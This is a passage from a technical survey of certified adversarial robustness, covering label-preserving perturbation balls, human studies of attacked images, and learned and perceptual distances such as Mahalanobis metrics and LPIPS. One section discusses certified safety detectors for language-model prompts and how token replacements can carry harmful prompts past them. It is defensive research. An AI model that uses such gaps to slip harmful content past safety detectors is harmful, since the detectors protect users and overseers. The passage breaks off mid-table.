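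Lemma 7 of the paper is about a classifier that uses only the sign of x₂. Since x₂ is always 1 or −1, no change of up to 0.99 can flip its sign, so the classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − α/2, or 99% in the example. (The lemma does not account for the small share of wrong labels that the model assumes, which lowers the accuracy by about that share.) But a change slightly larger than 0.5 can flip x₁, and with it the true label. An attacker can therefore make the classifier disagree with the oracle on every input within a radius of 0.99, although its certified accuracy is almost perfect.

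Lemma 6 describes the opposite failure. Each weak feature contains little information, but their sum contains a lot, and an attacker can shift them all at once. With d = 10,000, changing each weak feature by 0.05 shifts the sum by 500, about five times its standard deviation. The lemma states that the most accurate classifier for the dataset is vulnerable to such changes, whose size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as d grows.

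The lemma is false as stated. The sign of x₁ is the oracle's label, and the labelling errors do not depend on the other features, so the most accurate classifier uses x₁ alone and tolerates any change below 0.5. The published proof assumes that this classifier also gives weight to the weak features. The conclusion holds in a variant that Tramèr and colleagues mention in a footnote, where x₁ is too hard for the learner to extract. The best available classifier then combines x₂ with the weak features, and in the example with d = 10,000, changes of 0.05 flip most of its answers.

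For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 1/2 as an overly robust feature. It probably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8 in general, but predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST and is robust to changes of 0.4. Test images were cleaned the same way as training images, so test accuracy cannot show whether a classifier relies on such a feature. Data augmentation, which varies these features during training, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

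### Do photographs change their label within the usual budgets?

Budgets for photographs are much smaller. The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust network with this budget. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000, that the network misclassified. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people did so with high confidence.

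By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the image now seemed to show another class. The rest showed nothing clear. So about 7% of the 10,000 balls contained an image that no longer fitted its original label. A classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at this radius would misclassify at least one image in each of those balls.

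The 7% is a rough figure. The raters also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. But the attack tried to fool the network rather than people, and nobody examined the 7,371 images that the network got right, so a search aimed at people might find more label changes.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a search of that kind on larger photographs. People rarely change their answer under random noise with an ℓ2 size of up to 30, and researchers had assumed the same of any change that small. Gaziv and colleagues used neural networks to design the changes, then showed viewers each image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories.

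Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed with a network trained to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 3 altered about 90% of human answers at a budget of 30. When these changes were designed to steer people towards a chosen category, people reported that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

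A budget of 30 is ten times the training budget of the network used to design the changes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image, it changes each value by about 20 grey levels out of 255, while a budget of 3 changes each by about 2. The experiment therefore does not show that people change their answers inside the ball of radius 3, but it does show that random noise and attacks on ordinary networks are poor tests of whether a ball is label-preserving.

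Robust training does not fully align a classifier's categories with people's either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. They searched an image generator's inputs for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 pictures. On the pictures where it was one of the two that disagreed, each classifier matched individual people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice matched them at least 85% of the time.

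The average is near 50% by design, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whichever label a person chooses. The informative result is that none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the others. Another 17 robust models, which had played no part in creating the pictures, allow a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures need not lie close to any photograph, so they show differences between robust classifiers and people but don't show label changes within a certified ball.

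Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident. Some of the images classified as cats still look like noise. The researchers then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in, using a measure that equals m when the variation is spread evenly over m directions. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the estimate is about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second estimate gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Across 18 networks, more robust ones had lower estimates, but even the most robust network's estimate was far above that for photographs.

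This matters for certificates because a classifier can be constant on a ball around meaningless noise as well as around a photograph. But the comparison with photographs probably overstates the difference between networks and people. If tiny changes never alter what people see, then the images people would call a cat include a small ball around every photograph of a cat, which extends in all 3,072 directions. The low numbers describe the photographs in a dataset, which are only a small part of the images people can label.

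### A semantic limit for text

Changing a few words can change the meaning of a text. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) study safety detectors, which judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. They measure distance as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attacker replaces. The detector averages its scores over many copies of the prompt with some tokens changed at random. The certificate gives the number of replacements an attacker can make without pushing this average below a threshold.

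Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make a harmful prompt harmless. If two separate words each reveal the harmful aim, K is 2. A ball of radius K around the harmful prompt contains a harmless one, so the true label can be constant only up to a radius of K − 1. Chen and colleagues call this limit the Human Bound. They estimated K themselves for 50 harmful prompts, which gave an average limit of 2.12 tokens. Their best detector, built on GPT-4o, had an average certified radius of 2.02.

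The limit applies to the oracle and, as Chen and colleagues point out, to the detector if everything it flags within the ball is harmful. Otherwise, the detector may keep flagging prompts after the harmful content is gone, and the certified radius can exceed K − 1. The two averages do not show whether this happens, because the radius may be too large for some prompts and smaller than necessary for others. For this detector, the resulting errors would be false alarms. If a certificate covered a verdict of "harmless", the same mistake would let harmful prompts through.

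The radii also depend on a very low threshold. The detector flags a prompt once its average score reaches 0.000046 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a check on several configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certified radius to zero.

With longer prompts, the certificate covers too little. When Chen and colleagues repeated each prompt five times, the average Human Bound rose to 14.60 tokens, but a detector built on Llama-3-8B reached a certified radius of only 6.62, so most of the harmful variants lie outside the certified ball. They conclude that the number of replaced tokens does not fully match meaning, and that future certificates may need a more semantic distance. Building one raises the problem of Lemma 4 again.

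### Are small radii sound?

Defenders of norm-based certificates can reply that these failures come from choosing too large a radius. The textbook-style work *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as parts of the specification. It says that neither norm it discusses perfectly models human perception, but that both are valuable because they define exactly what an attacker may do. Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness under norms a useful benchmark task.

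The reply is correct but incomplete. If almost all balls of a given radius are label-preserving, B is close to 1 and the certified accuracy is close to the accuracy that readers care about. The MNIST study refutes a certificate at radius 0.4 but has no bearing on one at 0.01. However, a small radius leaves larger harmless changes uncovered.

A network can also have a true certificate at a small radius and still be too invariant farther out. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on attacks with different ℓ∞ budgets and tested them on the relabelled digits with changes of 0.3 and 0.4. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Training for a small radius can therefore make other errors more common. The small certificates still hold, because the relabelled digits lie outside the certified balls.

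The earlier argument from the limits of eyesight applies only to changes too small for people to see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people were poor at detecting attacks with small budgets and much better at 8/255. The point at which changes become visible is a cautious limit for the radius, because a visible change may leave the label the same, as when people can see that an image is noisy and still recognise the dog in it.

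Above that point, the claim that balls are label-preserving needs a direct test. The studies described so far suggest what it should include:

- a random sample of inputs from the setting in which the classifier will work, including untidy ones
- a determined search for label changes inside each ball, with robust networks as guides and with people editing images by hand
- independent raters who do not know the original labels, a fixed rule for agreement, and unaltered images for comparison

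If such a search finds no label change in 300 balls, then with 95% confidence it would find one in fewer than 1% of all balls. With 50 balls, the limit is about 6%. Both limits cover only the label changes the search can find, and on MNIST a person with an image editor found far more label changes than the automated search did.

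## Which simple families of distances can be learned?

Researchers usually choose a norm before they look at the data. They could instead choose a small family of distances and use labelled examples or human judgements to select one member. A small family needs less data than a large one, but it may contain no distance that suits the oracle.

### Mahalanobis distances

According to *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013), most work on learned distances has concerned Mahalanobis distances. Such a distance applies a linear transformation G to both inputs and then takes the Euclidean distance. With M = GᵀG, its square is

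d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′).

A matrix M of this form is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv is nonnegative for every vector v. Its diagonal entries are weights for single features, much like the weights in the weighted Hamming distances of Döttling and colleagues, and its off-diagonal entries are weights for pairs of features. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, M has 307,720 independent entries.

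Suppose inputs have two features and the oracle labels each input by the sign of the first. The table gives the distance from (0.2, 0), which is labeled positive, to three other inputs.

| Distance from (0.2, 0) to | (0.3, 3), same label | (−0.2, 0), other label | (5, 0), same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.00 | 0.40 | 4.80 |
| M with diagonal 1 and 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.80 |

Shrinking the irrelevant second feature brings (0.2, 0) closer to (0.3, 3) than to (−0.2, 0), so the nearest-exemplar rule with these two inputs as exemplars now labels it correctly. As long as the second feature stays between −3 and 3, the rule errs only when the first feature is between 0 and about 0.05.

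The input (5, 0) is still misordered, as 5 was in the example with positive and negative numbers. No M can correct this, because (5, 0) and (−0.2, 0) differ from (0.2, 0) only in the first feature, so any M multiplies both distances by the same factor.

### Four points that no matrix can order

One might hope that the trouble comes only from far-off inputs such as (5, 0). But the family can also fail on four nearby points. Let the inputs be (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let the label be the product of the two coordinates. The first two points are positive and the last two negative. Write the diagonal entries of M as a and c and the off-diagonal entry as b. Alignment then requires, among other things:

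- From (1, 1), the point (−1, −1) must be closer than (1, −1). The squared distances are 4(a + 2b + c) and 4c, so a + 2b < 0.
- From (1, −1), the point (−1, 1) must be closer than (1, 1). The squared distances are 4(a − 2b + c) and 4c, so a − 2b < 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2a < 0. But a is the squared distance between two points that differ by 1 in the first coordinate, so it cannot be negative.

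There are eight comparisons of this kind among the four points. By the same reasoning, no M gets more than four of them right, which is the average for random guessing.

Adding the product of the coordinates as a third feature solves the problem, since a distance that uses only this feature is aligned on the four points. A designer who does not know which product matters could add all of them. MNIST images have 307,720 products of two pixels, counting squares, and a matrix over that many features has about 47 billion independent entries.

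M can also vary with x. If a = c = 1 and b is −0.9 at the positive points and 0.9 at the negative ones, all eight comparisons are correct. But choosing b correctly requires knowing the label of x, which the distance was supposed to help find.

### Fitting the matrix to judgements

Suppose a judge says that input a is closer to b than to c. This gives the condition

(a − b)ᵀ M (a − b) < (a − c)ᵀ M (a − c).

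The inputs are known, so the condition is linear in the entries of M. In the two-feature example, let M be diagonal with weights m₁ and m₂. The judgement that (0.2, 0) is closer to (0.3, 3) than to (−0.2, 0) becomes 0.01m₁ + 9m₂ < 0.16m₁, so m₂ must be less than a sixtieth of m₁. The matrices that satisfy a list of such conditions form a convex set, and standard methods find one in polynomial time if the set has a nonempty interior.

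According to *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), Xing and colleagues published the first method for learning such a matrix in 2002. Their judge labels each pair of inputs as similar or dissimilar. The method then maximises the total distance between dissimilar pairs while keeping the sum of squared distances between similar pairs at or below 1.

Class labels can replace the judge. In a set of 1,000 labelled images of digits, 100 of each digit, every image shares its label with 99 others and differs in label from 900. Combining each image with one from each group gives about 89 million comparisons, though they contain no more information than the 1,000 labels. If people compare the images directly, they may go by slant or stroke width instead of the digit, and the learned distance will reflect those features.

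Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, bound the number of answers the learner needs when the judge compares random triples of items and can make mistakes, but is more likely to be right than wrong on each question. They assume that the distance depends on only d combinations of the p features, so M has rank d. For items spread evenly in all directions, m comparisons bring the average loss to within about √(dp/m) of the best possible, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 784 pixels, d = 10 and a permitted excess loss of 0.1, that is roughly 784,000 comparisons. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method does much better in the worst case, even when only a few of the features matter.

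Fitting M under an explicit limit on its rank is NP-hard, so Jain and colleagues limit the sum of M's diagonal entries instead, which keeps the problem convex.

### Learning from comparisons without features

*Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the distance is a formula in known features. The judge sees three items, x, y and z, from a fixed collection of n, and says whether y or z is closer to x. The learner must predict the answers for new triples drawn in the same way. For 1,000 images, there are about 500 million possible questions.

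The number of answers needed depends on what the learner may assume. *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) later settled the case where the larger of the two distances is always at least 1 + α times the smaller. The table ignores constants and treats the permitted error as fixed.

| Assumption about the distance | Comparisons needed | For 1,000 images |
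|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, otherwise arbitrary | n² | 1,000,000 |
| Euclidean in d dimensions, d below n | nd | 10,000 if d = 10 |
| Distance along the branches of a tree | between n and n log n | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Euclidean in any dimension, with margin α | n/α² | 100,000 if α = 0.1 |

For an error of 1%, these figures are about 100 times larger if some distance in the family fits every answer, and about 10,000 times larger if none does. Requiring the distance to be a metric does not reduce the figure in the first row, because any symmetric function with values between 1 and 2 is a metric.

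The bound for d dimensions comes from counting sets of answers. The n items have nd unknown coordinates, and the answer to each question is the sign of a quadratic polynomial in them. A theorem from algebraic geometry limits m such polynomials to at most (8em/nd)^(nd) combinations of signs. When m = 8nd, this limit is about 174^(nd), but m questions have 2^m = 256^(nd) possible sets of answers. Some sets of answers therefore fit no arrangement of the items, so the VC dimension is below 8nd. For 1,000 images in ten dimensions, it is below 80,000.

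A margin doesn't change the counting bound, so Arvanitakis and colleagues use a different argument. They project all items onto a random line. With a margin of α, the order on the line agrees with slightly more than half of the answers, and the excess over half is proportional to α in any dimension. But if there are many more than n/α² questions and the answers are random, no arrangement on a line has that advantage. The margin reduces the number of answers needed for learning by excluding close comparisons, but an attacker who moves an input towards a class boundary creates them.

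Alon and colleagues also say that about n log n questions are enough if each one may depend on earlier answers. This cannot hold for arbitrary distances, because the n² in the table means that the number of possible sets of answers is exponential in n². Each answer gives only one bit, so the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to n². One of the two works they cite for the n log n figure is about arranging items in a hierarchy.

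A more serious limit for robustness is that the learner obtains positions only for the n items in the collection. It gets no rule for placing a new item, such as an altered image. Alon and colleagues suggest first sorting the items into k groups, which replaces n with the much smaller k. But if the groups are the true classes and the sorting works for every image, it is already a perfect classifier.

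### When exact fitting is intractable

Fitting a Mahalanobis distance is easy when some M satisfies all the judgements. If a few judgements are wrong, there may be no such M, and the natural goal is to violate as few of them as possible. *Robust Mahalanobis Metric Learning via Geometric Approximation Algorithms* (Ihara Centurion, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem as highly non-convex. In its version, the judge marks pairs as similar or dissimilar, and M must keep similar pairs within one distance and dissimilar pairs beyond another.

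Their algorithm draws many random subsets of the judgements, some of which are likely to contain no wrong ones. It fits M exactly to each subset and keeps the matrix that violates the fewest judgements in the full set. The share of judgements this matrix satisfies is within ε of the best possible. The running time grows almost linearly with the amount of data when the number of features is fixed, but exponentially with the number of features. With 784 pixels, 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.1, the main term, (log n/ε)^d, is about 10¹⁴⁴⁰, even ignoring the constant in the exponent.

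When the positions of the items are also unknown, even consistent comparisons can be hard to satisfy. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, point out that it is NP-complete to decide whether points on a line can satisfy a given list of comparisons. Placing the items at random satisfies half of the comparisons on average. The paper proves that, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than half, even when some arrangement satisfies almost all of them. Many results of this type rely on this unproven conjecture.

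Extra dimensions help if the answers contain no contradiction, because n − 1 dimensions are then enough to satisfy them all. Arvanitakis and colleagues construct lists of comparisons that can be satisfied perfectly in D dimensions, but for which any arrangement in fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions satisfies barely more than half. A designer who picks too small a family may therefore learn almost nothing, however good the training method.

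These are worst cases. The 2026 paper on margins reports that finding even a local optimum can be intractable, but that popular methods usually reach almost zero training error. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) reports that theoretical results remain sparse for distances computed by deep networks.

### Certificates for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A learned distance can order the data well and still be easy to attack. *Sample complexity of learning Mahalanobis distance metrics* (2015) notes that comparing distances is typically a substitute for a particular prediction task. This comparison does not measure how far an attacker must move an input to change the order.

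Suppose there is a positive exemplar at (1, 0.1) and a negative one at (−1, −0.1). Under Euclidean distance, an attacker has to move an input that starts at the positive exemplar by about 1.0 before it is nearer to the negative one. Now suppose the second feature hardly varies within a class, so training stretches it by a factor of 100. The classes look better separated, but a change of about 0.1 in the second feature is now enough to change the predicted class.

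Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, train M to avoid this. Their judge supplies one label per training input and makes no comparisons. Let x⁺ be a training input with the label of x, and x⁻ one with another label. The smallest Euclidean change that makes x at least as close to x⁻ as to x⁺ has length

[d(x, x⁻)² − d(x, x⁺)²] / (2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖),

or zero if the numerator is negative. The formula is this simple because the attacker's change δ adds the same term, δᵀMδ, to both squared distances. The term cancels, which leaves a linear condition on δ.

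A classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training input can change its answer only if some x⁻ becomes at least as close as every x⁺. So for each x⁻, the largest value of the formula over all x⁺ is a lower bound on the change required, and the smallest of these bounds over all x⁻ is a certified radius. With 1,000 training inputs in ten equal classes, this takes 100 × 900 = 90,000 evaluations. For a vote among 11 neighbours, the sixth largest and sixth smallest values replace the largest and smallest.

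The method minimises a loss, averaged over the training inputs, that falls as the certified radius grows. It leaves each input out of its own set of neighbours, because otherwise each would be its own nearest neighbour and the error would be zero. To save time, each step uses only one random nearby x⁺ and one random nearby x⁻ per input. The step adjusts G instead of M so that M stays positive semidefinite. On USPS, a collection of handwritten digits, training took 146 seconds on an ordinary processor and about 11 on a graphics card.

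The table gives the constant-in-the-ball robust error on MNIST test images for ℓ2 changes up to the given radius. NCA and LMNN are standard methods that train M for nearest-neighbour accuracy. When the classifier uses one neighbour, Wang and colleagues can compute the smallest successful change, so the figures are exact.

| Distance | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% | 52.1% |
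| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% | 83.9% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Trained for robustness | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% | 45.5% |

LMNN slightly improves ordinary accuracy but loses almost all robustness. Robust training improves both, but the gain over Euclidean distance varies widely among the six datasets. On Splice, the robust error at radius 0.2 fell from 67.7% to 37.0%, while on Pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, it fell only from 34.7% to 34.4%. With 11 neighbours the certificate is loose. On MNIST at radius 1.0, it allows an error of up to 27.6%, but the strongest attack tried reached 7.7%.

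M shapes the classifier, but the certified radius is still Euclidean, so learning M does not give a better measure of what an attacker may do. In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the training inputs are (0.3, 3) and (−0.2, 0) and the learned M has diagonal 1 and 0.0001. The certified radius at (0.2, 0) is then about 0.15, below the distance of 0.2 at which the true label changes. If the negative training input is (−5, 0) instead, the same M gives a radius of 2.55, and the certified ball contains many negative inputs.

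*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) uses a Mahalanobis distance to limit the attacker's changes. One of its choices for M is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which makes a change of a given size count for less in directions where the data vary widely. This choice needs no judge, but a feature that varies widely can still determine the label. Suppose that, within each class, the feature that determines the label has a standard deviation of 10 and an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. Moving the first from 0.2 to −0.2 changes the label but is a distance of only 0.04, while moving the second by 0.1 leaves the label unchanged but is a distance of 1.

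A more flexible family lets the distance vary from place to place. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) gives a certificate for such distances, again using the m/L rule and a Euclidean ball. The gap m is the distance to the nearest training input of any other class minus the distance to the nearest training input of the predicted class. L is 2κ if moving the input a Euclidean distance s changes its learned distance to any training input by at most κs.

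### Learning similarity from a fairness judge

Research on algorithmic fairness faces a closely related problem, because it needs a distance that nobody knows how to write down. Individual fairness requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. This is a Lipschitz condition: the classifier's output probabilities for two people u and v may differ by at most D(u, v), a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how different the two people are for the task.

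Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes to learn D from a person who has good judgement and knows the task. This person can easily answer whether a is closer to b or to c, but finds it hard to give the number D(u, v), so the method should rarely require that number.

The method picks a representative person r and works as follows:

1. Sort the N people by their distance from r, using only easy questions. This takes on the order of N log N of them, or about 10,000 for 1,000 people.
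2. Ask for the distance from r to the first and last person on the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a tolerance α, split the list in half and repeat for each half.
3. Estimate the distance between any x and y as the difference between their distances from r.

By the triangle inequality, this difference is at most D(x, y) plus a rounding error of at most α. If x is at distance 0.5 from r and y is at distance 0.2, then x and y are at least 0.3 apart. But if both are at distance 0.5, the estimate is 0, although the true distance could be as large as 1.

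Ilvento states that the number of hard questions is at most on the order of 1/α or log N, whichever is larger, but this is too low in the worst case. Suppose the distances of 1,000 people from r rise in nine jumps of 0.11, with about 110 people between jumps and differences too small to matter elsewhere. With α = 0.1, the method has to locate every jump, which takes about seven questions each, or about 60 in total. In general, the number can grow like the product of 1/α and log N, which is still far less than one hard question per person.

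To measure distances between people who are equally far from r, the method uses several random representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. The number needed depends on how tightly the population clusters. In Ilvento's example, people are points in a square with sides of length 1, and 31% of them have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. By the paper's formula, about 155 representatives are enough for a 95% chance of success. Sorting 1,000 people for each representative would take about 1.5 million easy questions, or about 90 days without a break at five seconds per question. The guarantee, of a kind Ilvento calls conservative, covers only pairs with at least one member in the dense part, and the estimated distances for those pairs can still be up to 0.6 too small.

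Ilvento handles people the judge has not seen by assuming that an efficient learner can predict whether a person lies within a given distance of a representative. This prediction is a classification problem. Under an aligned distance for digits, the inputs within a suitable distance of a 3 are exactly the 3s, so the assumption would mean that the labels are learnable.

The main results also assume a judge who is consistent and never changes opinion, or several judges who always agree. In a relaxed version, the judge may give slightly wrong numbers and call a comparison "too close to call", but the learned distance then has larger errors. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) mentions other methods that need no distance, only a judge who points out unfair treatment. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected human judgements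 about predictions of criminal reoffending and used them to test several ways of learning a distance.

Ilvento's guarantee also protects against overestimating D, whereas a certificate needs protection against underestimating it. Underestimating D is harmless for fairness, because it only forces the classifier to treat more people alike. An estimate of 0 for every pair, for example, permits only constant classifiers, which are perfectly fair by this definition. For a certificate, underestimating the distance enlarges the ball, which may then contain inputs with other labels. A certificate would need an upper bound on D, but differences between distances from a representative can only give lower bounds.

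## How well do neural perceptual distances work?

A Mahalanobis distance applies a single linear transformation, which is not enough even for four points whose label is the product of two coordinates. Deep networks apply many nonlinear transformations in sequence, and researchers have used these networks to build distances between images. These distances match human judgments of similarity far better than norms do, at least on images that have not been adversarially altered.

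### How LPIPS compares two images

Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, in 2018. It uses a convolutional network, in which each layer outputs a grid with a list of numbers, one per channel, at every position. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute the distance in four steps:

1. Run both images through the same trained classifier and record the output of every layer.
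2. Divide the list at each position by its Euclidean length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Divide all numbers in a layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join the results into one long list φ(x) per image and take the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Suppose the network has one layer with two positions and two channels. The first image gives (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the second gives (6, 8) and (0, 2). Step 2 turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) for the first image and (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) for the second. The lists at the first position are identical because step 2 keeps only the proportions between channels. At the second position the squared difference is 2, which step 3 halves, so the distance is 1. If the outputs are never negative, a network with five layers gives distances of at most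 √10, or about 3.2.

Some papers leave out the final square root. This does not affect which of two images is closer, but squared distances break the triangle inequality, which some certificates need. On a line, for example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

The original LPIPS also gives each channel a weight. According to *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023), the designers of LPIPS took the features from AlexNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and fitted the weights to BAPPS, a large dataset of human judgements. Each judgement records which of two distorted versions of a reference image a person found closer to it. A small extra network predicts this choice from the distances between the reference and each version.

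BAPPS therefore contains only opinions about similarity, and the knowledge of labels comes from AlexNet. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights, because LPIPS agrees well with people without them, so everything their version has learned comes from a classifier's training labels. This fits Lemma 4, because computing the distance first requires training a classifier, which solves part of the oracle's task.

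### Training against perceptual attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues want a classifier that resists every change too small for people to notice. Ideally, they would limit the true perceptual distance between the original image and the attacked one, meaning how different the two look to people. No program can compute that distance, so they use LPIPS instead.

Their strongest attack searches for an image x′ that maximises

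[best score of a wrong label − score of the true label] − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero while x′ stays within LPIPS distance ε of the original and grows steadily beyond that distance. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a misclassified image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training runs a faster version of this attack at every training step and trains the network to label the altered images correctly.

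The LPIPS features can come from a separate network or from the classifier under attack. Using the classifier's features replaces the oracle's distance with the predictor's own, in the framework of Wang, Gao and Qi. The distance then ignores whatever the classifier ignores.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained networks on five attacks they had not used in training: ℓ2 changes, ℓ∞ changes, slight spatial distortions, recolouring, and changes to an image's JPEG representation. An image counted as correct only if the network withstood all five. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for training against ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for training against ℓ∞ attacks.

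This is strong evidence that LPIPS covers a wider range of harmless changes than any single norm. But the evidence comes from tests against particular attacks, not from a proof. The LPIPS attack also reduced the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100.

Laidlaw and colleagues also asked online workers how noticeable seven types of adversarial change were, each at several strengths. LPIPS correlated well with the answers for all seven types. However, this correlation was measured only on sampled images, and an attacker might still find exceptions by searching for them.

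### Keeping the true label fixed

Another difficulty is that some larger changes alter the true label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) studies ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. An attack of this size can make a frog look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog".

Doubling the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the accuracy of standard adversarial training on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. With TRADES, another common training method, the same change lowered accuracy under a strong attack of size 16/255 from 19.3% to 10.1%, even though the network had now trained against attacks of that size.

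Their own method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, raises the budget gradually. Up to three quarters of the final budget, it works like ordinary adversarial training. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of training step:

- **With LPIPS:** The attack maximises the classification loss minus the LPIPS distance from the original, which favours changes that keep the true label. The network learns to give the same answer as for the original.
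- **Without LPIPS:** The attack maximises the classification loss alone, which tends to add features of another class. The network learns to give a mixture of its answers to the original and to a more strongly altered version. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the target for the frog might be 80% "frog" and 20% "deer".

Nobody labels the altered images, so the method uses the network's prediction on the strongly altered version in place of the oracle's label. Addepalli and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. At 16/255, they test with gradient-free attacks because they expect these attacks to preserve the label. The reported robustness therefore depends on this expectation as well as on the network.

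LPIPS computed from an ordinary AlexNet did not separate label-changing attacks from label-preserving ones, but LPIPS computed from an adversarially trained network did. Getting a distance that helped train a robust classifier therefore required a fairly robust classifier first. The paper also cites Tramèr and colleagues on the difficulty of finding an aligned distance.

### Attacks on the distance itself

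A distance computed by a neural network can have adversarial examples of its own. An attacker may change an image's label while keeping the distance small, so that a ball contains images with different labels. An attacker may also make a harmless change that produces a large distance, which puts the image outside the ball, where the certificate doesn't apply.

Ghazanfari and colleagues showed that LPIPS can assign large distances to harmless changes. They searched for ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.05, or about 13 of 255 grey levels, that maximize LPIPS. For nearly all validation images in ImageNet-100, LPIPS rose above 0.5, the level at which people notice a difference according to the study by Laidlaw and colleagues. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible. This may be an overstatement, since people detect many smaller attacks, of size 8/255, but the pictures still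 show the same objects.

They also measured how often LPIPS agrees with people about which of two distorted images is closer to a reference. Guessing would score 50%. For distortions produced by convolutional networks, LPIPS scored 83.5% without an attack and 68.4% when an attacker could change one of the distorted images by up to 8/255. Their remedy, R-LPIPS, also fits the weights to attacked images. It scored 83.0% without an attack and 74.8% under the same attack.

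Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 networks of Laidlaw and colleagues with changes limited by R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. With a limit of 0.5, the better network's accuracy was 9.8% under the LPIPS attacks and 0.2% under the R-LPIPS attacks. But the two limits are hard to compare, because R-LPIPS gives small changes much lower values than LPIPS does, so the same limit can allow larger changes. The threshold of 0.5 also comes from human judgements about LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues say that the changes are invisible, but the comparison would be stronger if people had rated the images.

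Newer distances agree with people more often but can be even easier to attack. DreamSim combines features from three large networks: CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINO, which learned from unlabeled images. Its designers then fine-tuned it on NIGHT, a dataset in which people chose which of two variations was closer to a reference image. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked DreamSim by altering only the reference image. The table shows the percentage of choices on which each distance agreed with people as the attack's ℓ2 size increased.

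| Distance | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
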